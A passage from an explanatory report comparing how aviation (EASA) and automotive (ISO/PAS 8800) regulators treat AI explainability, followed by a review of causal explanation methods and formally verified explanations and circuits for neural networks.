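Issue 02 contains 19 explainability objectives, numbered EXP-01 to EXP-19. EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. Unlike the FDA's definition of transparency, EASA's definition requires the information to be reliable.

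The first nine objectives serve developers, certification authorities and safety investigators. A company seeking approval should identify who needs explanations and for what purposes (EXP-01 and EXP-02). These should include at least strengthening the link between inputs and outputs, detecting leftover bias, and supporting the claim that the model has no unintended behaviours. The company should then document methods that meet those needs (EXP-03). For image networks, EASA's examples include pictures of what individual filters respond to, inputs that most strongly activate parts of the network, local approximations and saliency maps. EASA calls these examples illustrative and expects better techniques to emerge.

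These methods fall well short of the purposes. A picture of a filter may suggest that the network uses runway edges, but it can't show that the network has no unintended behaviours. Under EXP-03, the company has to argue that its chosen method satisfies the need, and EASA provides no test of whether it does. Elsewhere in the paper, EASA lists "causal relationships" between input and output among the things engineers want to establish, but a saliency map can at most hint at one.

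EXP-04 to EXP-08 concern monitoring, and a developer could meet them without a conventional explanation method. The system should indicate its confidence in each output. It should also check that its outputs and confidence stay within set limits, and that its inputs stay inside the operational design domain, the range of conditions for which its developers designed and tested the model. Developers can test such monitors directly, for example by feeding the runway detector images of heavy fog and counting how often the monitor raises an alert. These objectives are therefore easier to verify than EXP-03, but a low confidence score doesn't show what the network relied on.

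EXP-09 calls for something like a flight recorder for the AI system. The recorded data should let investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, find where cooperation between the crew and the system got worse, and identify unexpected behaviour that helps to explain the accident. If the system is airborne, the memory should survive a crash and keep its contents for a long time without power. The data show what the model received and produced, but not why. However, an investigator who has the inputs and the exact model version can run the model again and change one thing at a time, much as the lender could with the refused loan. This works only if the model has not changed since the accident. EASA's plan to keep systems that learn in service out of safety-related uses for now helps to meet that condition.

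### Explanations for pilots and controllers

The other ten objectives concern the people who use the system in operation. How much explanation they need depends on how much authority the system has. EASA sees no need for anything new at Level 1A, where an AI might improve the display of nearby traffic without changing how the crew works. At Level 1B, an assistant might recommend an airport for a diversion, and the crew need some basis for accepting or rejecting it. At Level 2, the system can also carry out actions while a person oversees it. At Level 3B, there is nobody in the cockpit or control room to explain things to, but engineers and investigators would still need explanations.

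EASA says that explanations for users should be clear and unambiguous (EXP-11) and help them judge whether a decision is appropriate (EXP-12). The developer should adapt the detail to the task, the situation and the user's expertise (EXP-13), choose when the explanation appears (EXP-15), and let users ask for more (EXP-16). EASA accepts that an explanation has no real-time benefit in an urgent situation. The crew can then rely on what they learned about the system in training, which EASA calls "latent explainability", and receive the explanation afterwards. The FDA, by contrast, treats urgency as a reason to keep software under device regulation.

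EASA doesn't treat trust as a goal in itself, and points out that an explanation warning of a malfunction won't increase trust in the system. But it suggests that users who trust a system may accept less detail. This saves time in a busy cockpit, but it gives the pilots who trust the system most the least information for catching an error.

EXP-17 requires explanations to be true. The applicant should "ensure the validity of the specified explanation" for each output relevant to the user's task. In a made-up case, an assistant recommends diverting to a nearer airport and gives thunderstorms at the destination as the reason, when the recommendation depended mostly on fuel. If the storms clear, the crew may carry on with too little fuel. A false explanation could therefore contribute to an accident even if it is clear, relevant and well timed.

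EASA describes how a developer might comply with the objectives on clarity, relevance, detail and timing, but gives no means of compliance for validity. EXP-17 also does not specify whether a valid explanation must match what the model computed or only be correct about the world. In the diversion example, the report of thunderstorms was true but was not why the assistant recommended the diversion.

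EASA plans to use research, certification projects and industry standards to develop the means of compliance that are still missing. Its main research project on approving machine learning, MLEAP, studied data quality, robustness and how well models generalise to new inputs. That work is relevant to testing a model, but it doesn't establish how to test an explanation.

For now, EASA controls the risk mostly by restricting what AI may do. Aviation assigns each component an assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. EASA will initially accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only in components at level C or lower. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, the limit is level D. Developers may not claim a lower level for an AI component on the grounds that the surrounding system provides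 protection. A convincing explanation doesn't lift any of these limits. EASA's approach is therefore stricter than the Financial Stability Institute's proposal for banks, which would let much better performance make up for some lack of explainability.

### What binds manufacturers today

Issue 02 is not binding by itself. EASA calls it a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, but can cite it in the documents that set expectations for an individual certification project. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA has already used it this way for early applications, and that the industry expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois writes that runway-overrun warning systems are likely to be approved first, followed by traffic detection systems.

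EASA has proposed firmer rules but has not yet adopted them. Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. It responds to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU AI Act, which includes Articles 13 and 14 on transparency and human oversight. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the consultation ran for three months and was the first step of a longer rulemaking task. The terms of reference, in EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, take Issue 02 as the starting point, so the rules may mainly change the legal weight of the objectives rather than their content. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that it intends to keep the limit on criticality at first and to exclude systems that continue to learn in service.

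EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. It also covers Level 3, where the user may be remote or absent. The changes would make explanations for engineers and investigators relatively more important, since a Level 3 system may have no pilot to question a strange recommendation.

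There is little sign that EASA has meanwhile worked out how to check an explanation. In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes explainability as the information that people need to understand a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. The paper suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants. Several are about evidence for the model and one is about how the applicant has handled explanations, but none is about how often the explanations are wrong. EASA does propose that an AI tool be qualified if a safety-related activity relies on its output without independent verification, and the same reasoning could extend to software that produces explanations.

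EUROCAE and SAE, an American engineering association, are writing a joint standard on machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, meant to provide a process for certifying AI in safety-related products. It was still unpublished in February 2026. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) expected the first edition that year and wrote that aviation still had no certification process for AI-based systems. They also note that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools and methods for reaching them.

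The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual products. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes, a level D function that only advises the pilot. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins's initial submission covered the network's design and operating conditions, its training data and process, and test results. This material does not explain individual recommendations. The FAA's plans also leave room for approval without explanation, because applicants will have to show that AI decisions trace back to requirements and that people can either understand or oversee them.

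### Three standards for road vehicles

Carmakers work with three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), each covering a different source of danger. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a program crash. ISO 21448 covers vehicles that work as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation, such as a camera system that misses a pedestrian in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds material specific to AI. (ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard.) None of the three is itself a law, but a company that claims to conform to one must meet its normative clauses.

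Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, examined what these documents imply for explanations. All four authors work for NVIDIA, which supplies computing systems for self-driving cars. They report that ISO/PAS 8800 treats explainability as a safety-related property and describes how an AI failure develops. A triggering condition activates a fault or an insufficiency, which results in an AI error, and the error can then spread through the system. A car might fail to stop in this way:

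low sun → the network handles bright images badly → it misses a stop signal → the planning software has no reason to brake → the car enters the junction

The clause that sets out this chain is a definition, but later clauses require the safety analysis to identify the errors, faults and insufficiencies involved. Engineers want the whole chain because each link suggests a different remedy. They could add training images with low sun, install a second sensor that glare does not affect, or have the planning software slow down when the camera's confidence drops. ISO/PAS 8800 also lists techniques for the analysis, including counterfactuals and causal Bayesian networks, which represent causes and effects as a diagram with probabilities.

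Unlike the medical and financial rules, ISO/PAS 8800 therefore needs evidence in a particular form. It must show what led to what.

### A ranking is not a chain

SHAP, the explanation method that researchers on self-driving cars recommend most often, returns a ranked list of factors. Suppose a list puts "glare" first and "late braking" second. Glare may have caused the late braking, or both may have come from something else, such as a steep hill that exposes the camera to the sun and makes braking harder. The list would look the same in either case because it doesn't show what caused what. Priyadershi and colleagues conclude that improving SHAP's quality cannot turn its output into the causal chain that the safety analysis needs. They call this the "evidence-type gap".

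Priyadershi and colleagues base their argument on a hierarchy of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung covers associations, such as how far cars stray from the intended path when there is glare. The next rung covers interventions, such as how far they would stray if somebody added glare and changed nothing else. The top rung covers counterfactuals about a particular case, such as whether this car would have stopped without the glare. In Pearl's notation, the lowest rung is E[Y | X = x] and the next is E[Y | do(X = x)], where *Y* is the deviation and *X* the glare. If glare mostly occurs in evening traffic, only the first quantity includes the effect of the traffic. Priyadershi and colleagues place SHAP on the lowest rung.

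That is right for causes on the road, but it needs a qualification for the model itself. Changing a model's input and running it again is an intervention on the model, and many versions of SHAP do this thousands of times. They can therefore provide some causal information about how the model responds to its inputs, but they can't provide the order of events from the sunlight to the junction.

### Nineteen criteria and six methods

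To find out where this matters, Priyadershi and colleagues derived 19 criteria from the three ISO documents and AMLAS, a guide to safety assurance for machine learning. (EASA's objectives also number 19, by coincidence.) The criteria cover seven stages in the life of a driving system. There are four for hazard identification, two for safety requirements, three for data management, one for model development, two for verification, three for monitoring on the road and four for incident investigation. For example, one hazard identification criterion requires the output to contain a directed causal path from an input condition to hazardous behaviour, and one incident investigation criterion requires the output to distinguish a root cause from a symptom.

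The team then scored six methods on whether their type of output could satisfy each criterion, regardless of how well the method was implemented. A structural causal model, which is a diagram of arrows from causes to effects with equations for their strength, satisfies the criterion about a causal path because its arrows show the path. The team scored counterfactuals as "partial" on this criterion because they imply one path at a time, and scored SHAP as failing it.

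| Method | Typical output | Satisfies | Partial | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | Diagram of causes and effects | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | Path of a causal influence | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual | Changed input that alters the output | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | Ranked list of features | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Chain-of-causation trace | Short text with an action, target and reason | 3 | 9 | 7 |
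| Grad-CAM | Heatmap | 2 | 3 | 14 |

For each stage, they gave two points for "satisfies", one for "partial" and none for "fails", and compared the best causal method with the best of the other four:

gap = (best causal score − best non-causal score) / maximum possible score

Priyadershi and colleagues call a causal method necessary when its lead over the best non-causal method is at least 30% of the maximum score. Only three stages meet this threshold. In hazard identification, which has four criteria and a maximum of eight points, the structural causal model scored 8 and the best non-causal method, the counterfactual, scored 3, a gap of 62.5%. The gap was 50% for both data management and incident investigation. Non-causal methods did as well or better at the other four stages. For instance, SHAP is admissible for safety requirements and verification, and a written trace tied with the causal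 model for monitoring on the road.

The choice of 30% hardly affects the result, because any threshold up to 50% selects the same three stages. Lowering any single score by one step doesn't change the result either. At worst, it reduces the gap to 50% for hazard identification, 37.5% for incident investigation and 33% for data management.

These checks do not test the criteria themselves, which depend on how one reads the standards. The team took "causal" in Pearl's sense, although safety engineers often mean only a well-reasoned account of how one thing leads to another. They acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. They also inferred five of the criteria from the clauses instead of taking them directly from the wording. One of the five requires a numerical effect size and another requires control of confounding, as in the evening traffic example. Structural causal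 models are designed to provide both, so their clean record partly reflects the choice of criteria. Without the five inferred criteria, the stage totals still imply gaps of at least 33% for incident investigation and 50% for data management, but the minimum for hazard identification is only 25%. The verdict on hazard identification, the clearest of the three, may therefore be more sensitive to interpretation than it looks.

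The rubric is also applied to each method separately, whereas safety teams combine methods. An engineer might notice glare in a SHAP ranking, confirm its effect by brightening test images, and read the planning software's code to find out what happens when the camera misses a signal. Together these steps could produce the chain that ISO/PAS 8800 describes, even though SHAP alone fails the criterion.

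Finally, the team did all the scoring itself. It plans to have two or three outside experts repeat the scoring independently, and has committed to downgrading any verdict they contest. Until then, the scores are best read as the informed opinion of one company's engineers on what the standards require.

### Seven disturbances, three of them found

A method can produce the right type of output and still be wrong. For example, a causal diagram with false arrows would satisfy the criterion about a causal path. Priyadershi and colleagues studied this problem using a driving model that plans a path from camera images and writes a short reason for it. They disturbed the images from 1,996 real driving clips in seven ways (brightness, darkness, random noise, fog, motion blur, rain and a blocked sensor) at several strengths, producing 79,840 rows of data, or 40 per clip. They tested SHAP, a structural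 causal model and the driving model's own written reasons, and repeated the analysis on ten random splits of the clips.

Each method produced the type of output that the rubric predicted. The team calls this a sanity check, not a validation, because its predictions were based on descriptions of the methods. The contents of the outputs are more informative.

The team built the causal model with standard algorithms that look for statistical dependence between variables and draw an arrow when the evidence passes a threshold. At a strict significance level of 0.01, the diagram linked brightness, darkness and noise to deviations from the path in all ten splits, and never included fog, motion blur, rain or the blocked sensor. At the more usual level of 0.05, fog also appeared, but the other three were missing even at 0.10. An engineer who took the diagram as complete would have concluded that rain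 had no effect on the car.

All seven disturbances changed the path in a plain comparison of clean and disturbed clips. Priyadershi and colleagues attribute the missing arrows to a weak statistical test. The three disturbances with missing arrows had smaller effects, and the columns that recorded them were almost all zeros. They describe the plain comparison as correlational, which seems too modest. Because they added the disturbances to the clips themselves, the comparison is close to a controlled experiment, and the average difference is a reasonable estimate of what adding rain does. It doesn't show how the rain leads to the deviation, but a safety team that needed only the size of the effect could get it without a causal model.

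SHAP's results are harder to judge because the team applied it to a second model, trained to predict the size of the deviation, rather than to the driving model itself. That second model accounted for only about 12% of the variation on test clips, so even a perfect explanation of it would have been a poor guide to the driving model. In silent failures, where the path changed by more than a metre but the written reason stayed the same, SHAP ranked the actual disturbance among its top five features 52.9% of the time.

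One silent failure shows how all three methods can fail to lead an investigator to the cause. The car was slowly approaching a stop signal when the team brightened the image, and the planned path deviated by 32 metres. SHAP ranked brightness eighth. The causal model had the disturbance in its input data, but the anomaly it had learned to detect pointed to a later variable, which was a symptom. The written reason did not change, but this is true of every silent failure by definition, so a fairer test of the written reasons is the whole set of large deviations, where some part of the text changed in 48.4% of cases.

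Structural causal models get full marks on the rubric for distinguishing a root cause from a symptom. But when Priyadershi and colleagues tried to identify the disturbance only from its later effects, as an investigator might have to after a crash, they succeeded in 30.4% of cases, slightly less than the 30.8% they would have got by always guessing the most common disturbance. The experiment covers a single driving model and three of the six methods, so better algorithms or richer data might do much better. The researchers accept that a non-causal method can be more useful in practice than a poorly fitted causal one, for example to pick out disturbances worth investigating, as long as nobody presents its output as the causal evidence required for the safety analysis.

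## The view that an explanation needs a mathematical guarantee

In the driving experiment, the causal diagram had the right form for a safety analysis but left out rain. Some researchers respond to failures like this by asking for a proof. Most of them work in automated reasoning or neural network verification. In the first field, Joao Marques-Silva and his colleagues judge popular explanation methods against logical definitions of an explanation. Researchers in the second build programs that try to prove that a network's output has a stated property for every input in a given set.

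Supporters of this view argue that a heatmap's errors cannot be counted because there is no ground truth to compare it with. A certified explanation instead makes a claim that is either true or false of the model, such as "these three factors alone were enough for the refusal". If the claim is false, some input contradicts it, and an assessor can confirm this by running the model on that input. A proof that the claim is true covers every input in the stated set, including those no tester would have tried. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) consider such guarantees crucial for safety-critical systems and object that the usual methods of identifying important features offer none. On this view, an unproved explanation can help a developer look for faults, but a safety case should not depend on it.

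### Features that settle the output

A set of features is *sufficient* for an output if holding those features at their actual values fixes the output, whatever the others do. In symbols, a set S is sufficient for a model f at an input x if:

f(x′) = f(x) for every permitted x′ that matches x on S

All the features together are always sufficient, but listing them all explains nothing. Researchers therefore look for a *minimal* sufficient explanation, a set from which they can't remove any feature without losing the guarantee. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from a *minimum* explanation, which has the fewest features of any sufficient set. One decision can have several minimal explanations of different sizes.

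Suppose a model outputs 1 exactly when x1 is 1 and at least one of x2 and x3 is 1. At the input (1, 1, 0) it outputs 1, and holding x1 and x2 at 1 guarantees that output whatever the value of x3. Fixing x1 or x2 alone doesn't guarantee it, and neither does fixing just one of them together with x3 at 0, so {x1, x2} is the only minimal sufficient set. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) points out that such a set can be read as a rule: if x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, the output is 1.

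Logicians call a sufficient explanation abductive and its counterpart contrastive. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose change can flip the output while all other features stay the same. The example has two contrastive explanations, {x1} and {x2}, because setting either feature to 0 changes the output to 0.

Each kind of set determines the other. A sufficient set must contain at least one feature from every contrastive set, since otherwise changing only features outside the sufficient set could flip the output. The minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal sets that overlap every contrastive set, and the same holds with the two kinds swapped. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) concludes that a feature missing from all explanations of one kind is missing from all explanations of the other. It calls such a feature, like x3 here, irrelevant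 to the decision.

The refused loan is an example with more sets on each side. The applicant had 12 points for debt, 9 for recent applications, 5 for time in the job and 4 for credit history, and the lender refused anyone with more than 24. If each factor could independently fall to zero, changing debt alone could reverse the refusal, and so could changing recent applications alone. Changing time in the job or credit history could reverse it only if both changed. A minimal sufficient set therefore contains debt, recent applications and one of the other two, which gives 26 or 25 points. Unlike with SHAP, the lender doesn't have to choose a reference group, but the result depends on how far each factor can move, and the sets don't rank debt against recent applications.

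### A score for an irrelevant feature

Shapley values treat the same small model differently. They start from the average output when only some of the features are known. If all eight inputs are equally likely, the averages for the input (1, 1, 0) are:

| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 3/8 |
| x1 | 3/4 |
| x2 | 1/2 |
| x3 | 1/4 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 |
| x1 and x3 | 1/2 |
| x2 and x3 | 1/2 |
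| All three | 1 |

The Shapley value of a feature is the change in average output when the feature becomes known, averaged over all six orders in which the features could be revealed. In two orders, x3 comes first and lowers the average output from 3/8 to 1/4. In one order, it comes after x1 alone and lowers the average output from 3/4 to 1/2. In the other three, x2 is already known and x3 changes nothing. The Shapley value of x3 is therefore (−1/8 − 1/8 − 1/4)/6, or −1/12. The same calculation gives 5/12 for x1 and 7/24 for x2. So x3 gets a non-zero score although it belongs to no minimal sufficient set.

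*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that such scores lead people to analyse unimportant features or overlook important ones, and calls Shapley values for explainability, and any tool based on them, "fundamentally flawed". It says the problem arises because game theory lets any group of players form a coalition, whereas some groups of features shouldn't count in an explanation. In the example, all of x3's score comes from orders that treat x2 as unknown, even though x2 is 1 in the case being examined.

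The ranking in this example is still sensible, since x3 comes last, but Shapley values can also rank features wrongly. One made-up model gives a risk score of 1 whenever x2 is 1. When x2 is 0, the score is 0 if x1 is 1 and 4 if x1 is 0. At the input (1, 1), x2 alone determines the score. Yet learning x2 first lowers the average from 3/2 to 1, learning it after x1 raises the average from 1/2 to 1, and the two changes cancel. So x2 gets a Shapley value of 0, while x1, which is irrelevant at this input, gets −1/2. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) also reports problems with Shapley values in practical decision trees, so they aren't confined to contrived models.

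A defender of Shapley values can accept all this arithmetic and reply that they answer a different question. They divide the gap between this output and the average output, and a value of 0 for x3 really does make an output of 1 less likely on average. The negative score conveys that x3 counted against the result, which the sufficient set leaves out. Someone could also avoid the problem in the second example by asking why the score was exactly 1 rather than why it was that high. The Shapley values are then 1/2 for x2 and 0 for x1. (This doesn't help with the first example, where the output is already either 0 or 1.)

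The reply justifies Shapley values as a description of average influence. But it doesn't help an engineer who needs to know whether changing x3 would change the decision, because a score of −1/12 is compatible with either answer.

### How a verifier builds an explanation

With three yes-or-no features, anyone can check all eight possible inputs. An image of a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard test set, has 784 pixels of varying brightness, so the check needs a verifier. Researchers also limit how far each free pixel's brightness may differ from its original value. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), for example, defines a minimal sufficient explanation within a fixed radius, usually written ε. The guarantee covers only inputs inside that radius.

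A single query to the verifier fixes some features, frees the rest, and asks whether the classification stays the same throughout the region. De Palma and his co-authors describe how a modern verifier tries to answer:

1. It calculates a lower bound on the margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the score of its closest rival. To do this for the whole region at once, it replaces the network's non-linear units with simpler linear limits. If the lower bound is above zero, no permitted change can alter the classification.
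2. It also searches for a counterexample, an input inside the region that the network classifies differently.
3. If neither attempt succeeds, it picks a unit whose input could be positive or negative and treats the two cases separately, which makes the limits tighter. Each split can double the number of cases, so the work can grow exponentially.
4. If the time runs out, the query ends without an answer.

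The algorithm builds an explanation by freeing one feature at a time. The feature stays free if the verifier proves that the classification holds. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the algorithm fixes the feature again and adds it to the explanation.

De Palma and colleagues illustrate this with a small classifier for breast cancer data that has nine features. The verifier proves that the first five can vary together. Freeing the sixth as well produces a counterexample, so it is added to the explanation. The seventh query times out, the eighth feature can also vary, and the ninth query times out. The standard procedure puts features 6, 7 and 9 in the explanation. They are sufficient, but 7 and 9 are included only because their queries timed out, so the set may not be minimal.

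The alternative keeps a separate list of "unknown" features and lets them vary in later queries. This enlarges the search region, which makes counterexamples easier to find. In the example, the verifier finds them for features 8 and 9, so the explanation has three features with counterexamples (6, 8 and 9) and one unknown (7). It is larger than the standard explanation, but the reader can see which features are backed by a counterexample.

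Testing every feature separately and freeing all those that pass is unsound, although it would be faster. In the three-feature model at (1, 1, 1), changing either x2 or x3 alone doesn't affect the output, but changing both turns it to 0. Boumazouza and colleagues, who include researchers at Airbus, solve this by calculating a guaranteed margin and the most that each feature could reduce it. If the margin is 10 and four features could reduce it by 2, 3, 4 and 6, the first three can safely vary together because their reductions total 9. With several rival classes, each has its own margin. The algorithm frees the features with the smallest reductions first, recalculates the reductions over a smaller region, and repeats until it can free no more.

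### Explanations of hundreds of pixels

De Palma and colleagues measured how the cost grows with the network. These are their averages for MNIST digits, using their fastest algorithm on one graphics processor:

| Network | Non-linear units | Digits tested | Pixels in the explanation, out of 784 | Time per digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 10 | 20 | 100 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| Two hidden layers of 50 | 100 | 100 | 83 | 48 seconds |
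| 3-layer convolutional | About 25,000 | 10 | 255 | 10 minutes |
| 7-layer convolutional | About 230,000 | 3 | 457 | 74 minutes |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the radius rises from 0.1 to 0.25 and the last two rows use the version with unknown features. For the largest network, the standard procedure took about four hours per digit, and seven hours per image on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. It found no counterexamples, so every pixel in those explanations was included because of a timeout. The version with unknown features found counterexamples for 207 of the 457 pixels on MNIST. De Palma and colleagues describe one of the standard explanations as too large to be meaningful, although they think the pixels with counterexamples point to a recognisable change of digit.

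Boumazouza and colleagues got much faster results on smaller networks with an ordinary Apple processor. For a convolutional network on MNIST, the best earlier method, VeriX+, took 57 seconds and returned 160 pixels, while theirs took under 6 seconds and returned 122. On traffic signs, they cut the time from 185 seconds to 7 and the explanation from 338 features to 322. For a fully connected network on traffic signs, however, the explanation was slightly larger (333 features rather than 313). The fast version can also keep features that an exact verifier would remove. Adding such a verifier reduced the 122 pixels to 114 but raised the total time to 34 seconds.

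An explanation also depends on the order in which the algorithm frees features. De Palma and colleagues tried two orders on the same traffic-sign network and got explanations averaging 737 and 352 pixels. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that choosing a good order is circular, because it requires knowing which features matter, and the explanation is supposed to reveal that.

### Circuits with a proof of agreement

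Two papers from February 2026 extend guarantees to the circuits studied in mechanistic interpretability. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a verifier to prove that a circuit agrees with the full network over a region of inputs. Researchers usually test a circuit only on sample inputs, by setting all the other components to a constant, often zero, and checking whether the output stays close to the original.

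The method joins the full network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. The verifier must then prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a tolerance δ for every input within a small radius of three correctly classified test images (or, in one task, three with small errors). The algorithm starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time, leaving a component out only if the proof succeeds without it. The team built about 100 circuits per network this way, and about 100 more by testing only the images themselves.

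| Task | Components in the network | Average circuit from samples | Sampled circuits that held over the region | Average proved circuit | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31 | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

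All the proved circuits held over the region, as they had to by construction. Many of the sampled circuits failed, even though they matched the network on the images the team had used to find them. In the taxiing task, where a network reads synthetic runway images, nine in ten failed. The proved circuits in that task needed only about one more component than the sampled ones, which supports the argument that testing a few points is a poor substitute for a guarantee over a region.

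Hadad and colleagues also question replacing removed components with a constant. A value of zero, for example, may never occur in normal operation, so they prove agreement for every combination of values that the removed components could take for some input in the region. Circuits that researchers had found by using zeros or average values met this standard in 33% to 63% of cases.

A proved circuit need not be the smallest one, or the only one. The paper's appendix gives a network with three hidden units. For an input x between 0 and 1, each unit returns x, and the output is the first minus the second plus the third, which is also x. Removing any one unit changes the output, so an algorithm that removes units one at a time keeps all three. But removing the first two together leaves the third, which reproduces the output exactly, as the first unit alone would. Two circuits with no hidden unit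 in common can therefore both have a valid proof. For negative inputs, the first unit returns 0 and the third still returns x, so a proof that also covered negative inputs would rule out the circuit containing only the first unit.

Researchers can also use an explanation to prove a bound on the model's performance, an approach known as compact proofs. In the three-feature example, the rule "if x1 and x2 are 1, the output is 1" establishes the output for two of the eight inputs in one step. For a larger model, a good account of its mechanism could replace more separate checks than anyone could run, while a mistaken account would give a weak bound or no proof. The length and strength of the proof therefore measure the explanation's quality. However, the approach needs a nearly complete account of how the model works, because the bound has to allow for the worst that any unexplained part could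 do.

### Stable circuits that disagree with the model

The second paper, *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), instead certifies that a circuit won't change much when researchers edit the dataset they used to find it. To find a "crocodile" circuit, for example, a researcher runs a discovery method on crocodile photographs. Replacing a few photographs can produce a very different circuit, which suggests that the circuit partly reflects the choice of photographs.

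Anani and colleagues delete each of 50 photographs with a probability of 60%, run the discovery method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the certified circuit if they can be confident that its true rate of selection is above 95%. They certify it as outside the circuit if the rate is below 5%, and otherwise abstain. For a threshold τ and a deletion probability p, the number of edits covered is:

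r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, r is 1. The deletions remove any one edited photograph in 60% of the runs, so the edit can affect at most 40% of them. A component with more than 95% of the votes therefore keeps at least 55%. Two edits could affect 64% of the runs, enough to overturn the majority.

This argument shows that a component keeps its majority. The paper's theorem is the stronger claim that the certified decision itself will not change. But suppose a component appears in every run until someone adds an odd photograph that makes the discovery method drop it. The photograph is kept in 40% of the runs, so the component's share falls to 60%. That is still a majority, but it is below the 95% threshold, so a single edit has removed the component from the certified circuit.

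For language tasks on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, the team reports guarantees against up to 59 edits to a set of 100 prompts. They reach that number by deleting each prompt with 99% probability, so a run uses one prompt on average.

The method is fast because the team can reuse most of the computation. Certifying a circuit in ResNet-101, an image classifier with 3,840 candidate components, took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1 second for an ordinary circuit. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the best certified circuits used 34% of the components and recognised 95% of the images of their class, while ordinary circuits used 70% of the components and recognised 83% of the images.

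However, a stable explanation can still be wrong. A discovery method that returned the same arbitrary circuit for every dataset would be perfectly stable. In the team's tests on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, the certified circuits behaved very differently from the network. The full network recognised 7% of the images and the circuits 94%, so on average a circuit and the network gave different answers for at least 87% of the images. Anani and colleagues take the high accuracy as a sign that the circuits capture the concept. That may be right, but the circuits are a poor explanation of what the network did with those photographs. The test also favours the circuits, because each one sees only images of its own class. A crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100%.

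The components that the method leaves out are also a concern. For the class "digital watch", certified components responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the components it abstained on responded to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues count leaving these out as an advantage because it removes misleading cues, though they warn that people could mistake a certified circuit for a complete account of the model. If the network partly relies on wrists, a safety assessor needs to know that, just as the assessor of an X-ray classifier needs to know about laterality markers.

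### Networks too large to verify

Researchers admit that their methods don't scale. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) acknowledges that verifiers still can't handle state-of-the-art networks, and notes that finding the smallest sufficient set for a general network is "Σ₂ᵖ-hard". Computer scientists believe such problems are even harder than NP-complete ones, so faster computers alone are unlikely to solve them. Hadad and colleagues worked with at most 72 components. For a radiograph of 320 by 320 pixels, freeing one pixel at a time would take 102,400 queries, or 71 days if every query ran to a 60-second limit.

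If developers grouped the pixels into 100 patches, the same procedure would need only 100 queries, although each query would still involve the whole network and the explanation would be coarser. Developers could also train networks to be easier to verify, as the creators of the largest network in De Palma's experiments did. Verifiers are also improving quickly, which is the reply researchers in this field give most often.

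A better reply for finance is to choose a model that suits the proof. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* gives exact guarantees for neural additive models, which add up the outputs of small networks that each see only one or a few features. When the features take a limited number of values, as many entries on a loan application do, the method can try every value and needs no verifier. A lender could probably meet a demand for proof this way. However, the reply is considerably weakened by the need to replace the opaque model with one that is already much easier to understand.

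### Regions too small to matter

A proof that covers only a tiny region may have little relevance to real use. Hadad and colleagues used a radius of 0.001 for traffic signs. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, that is about a quarter of the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, so the original photograph would be the only such file inside the region. Fog, rain or a different X-ray machine changes an image far more.

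Larger regions tend to make the explanation useless to an assessor, because the circuit grows to include almost the whole network. When Hadad and colleagues raised the radius on MNIST from 0.01 to 0.05, the average proved circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 31 neurons. For aircraft taxiing, raising it from 0.005 to 0.01 made the circuit include nearly the whole network. These results may be true to the model, which perhaps has no small circuit that works over a wide region.

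Defenders can answer that a proof can cover regions other than a small box around an image. An engineer could treat the darkness of a scene as a single quantity and ask for a proof over a wide range of it, and a bank could ask for one over the full range of incomes and debts. This works for changes that can be described exactly. It is much harder for fog or a new group of patients, and the developer would need separate evidence that the mathematical description matches what happens on the road or in the hospital. Small regions are still useful as a first test, because a circuit that fails there cannot be said to hold more widely.

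### Proving the wrong thing

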